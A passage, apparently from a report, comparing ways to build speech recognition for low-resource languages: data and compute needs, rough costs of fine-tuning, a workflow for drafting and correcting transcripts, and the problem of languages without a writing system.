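| Remedy | Data needed in the language | Computing needed | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family connector | 6 to 14 hours in the test, plus speech in related languages | Four mid-range graphics processors | A research group |
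| Adapter | Transcribed speech, 30 hours or more per language in WAXAL | A short training run on part of the model | A research group or small company |
| Ten examples | Ten transcribed recordings | No training, but a very large model for every use | Speakers with access to a hosted model |
| Fine-tuning for one language | 5 to 10 hours in the test | One hour on 32 processors for the small model | A university or small company |
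| New recordings | None at the start | Little | Local organisations with funding |

Computing is a minor expense for a single language. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, fine-tuning the small Omnilingual model would cost about $100. Staff time would cost more, as would recruiting speakers, paying transcribers and checking their work. Cheney (2025) reported that a group of donors had committed $10 million to including African languages in AI models.

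A community starting from nothing could use the ten-example model to draft transcripts, correct them until it has several hours of transcribed speech, and then fine-tune a small model of its own. This might take less work than transcribing from scratch, although correcting a draft with a 14% CER could take as long as typing. Any mistakes the correctors missed would also end up in the training data. Nobody has yet compared the two methods for accuracy and the work involved.

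All of these methods need written transcripts. Keren and colleagues included only languages with an established writing system. They cite a catalogue that lacks sufficient information about the scripts of 2,586 languages, though some of those languages do have a script in use. Speakers of a language without a script would have to either agree on how to write it first or use a system that answers or translates speech without transcribing it.
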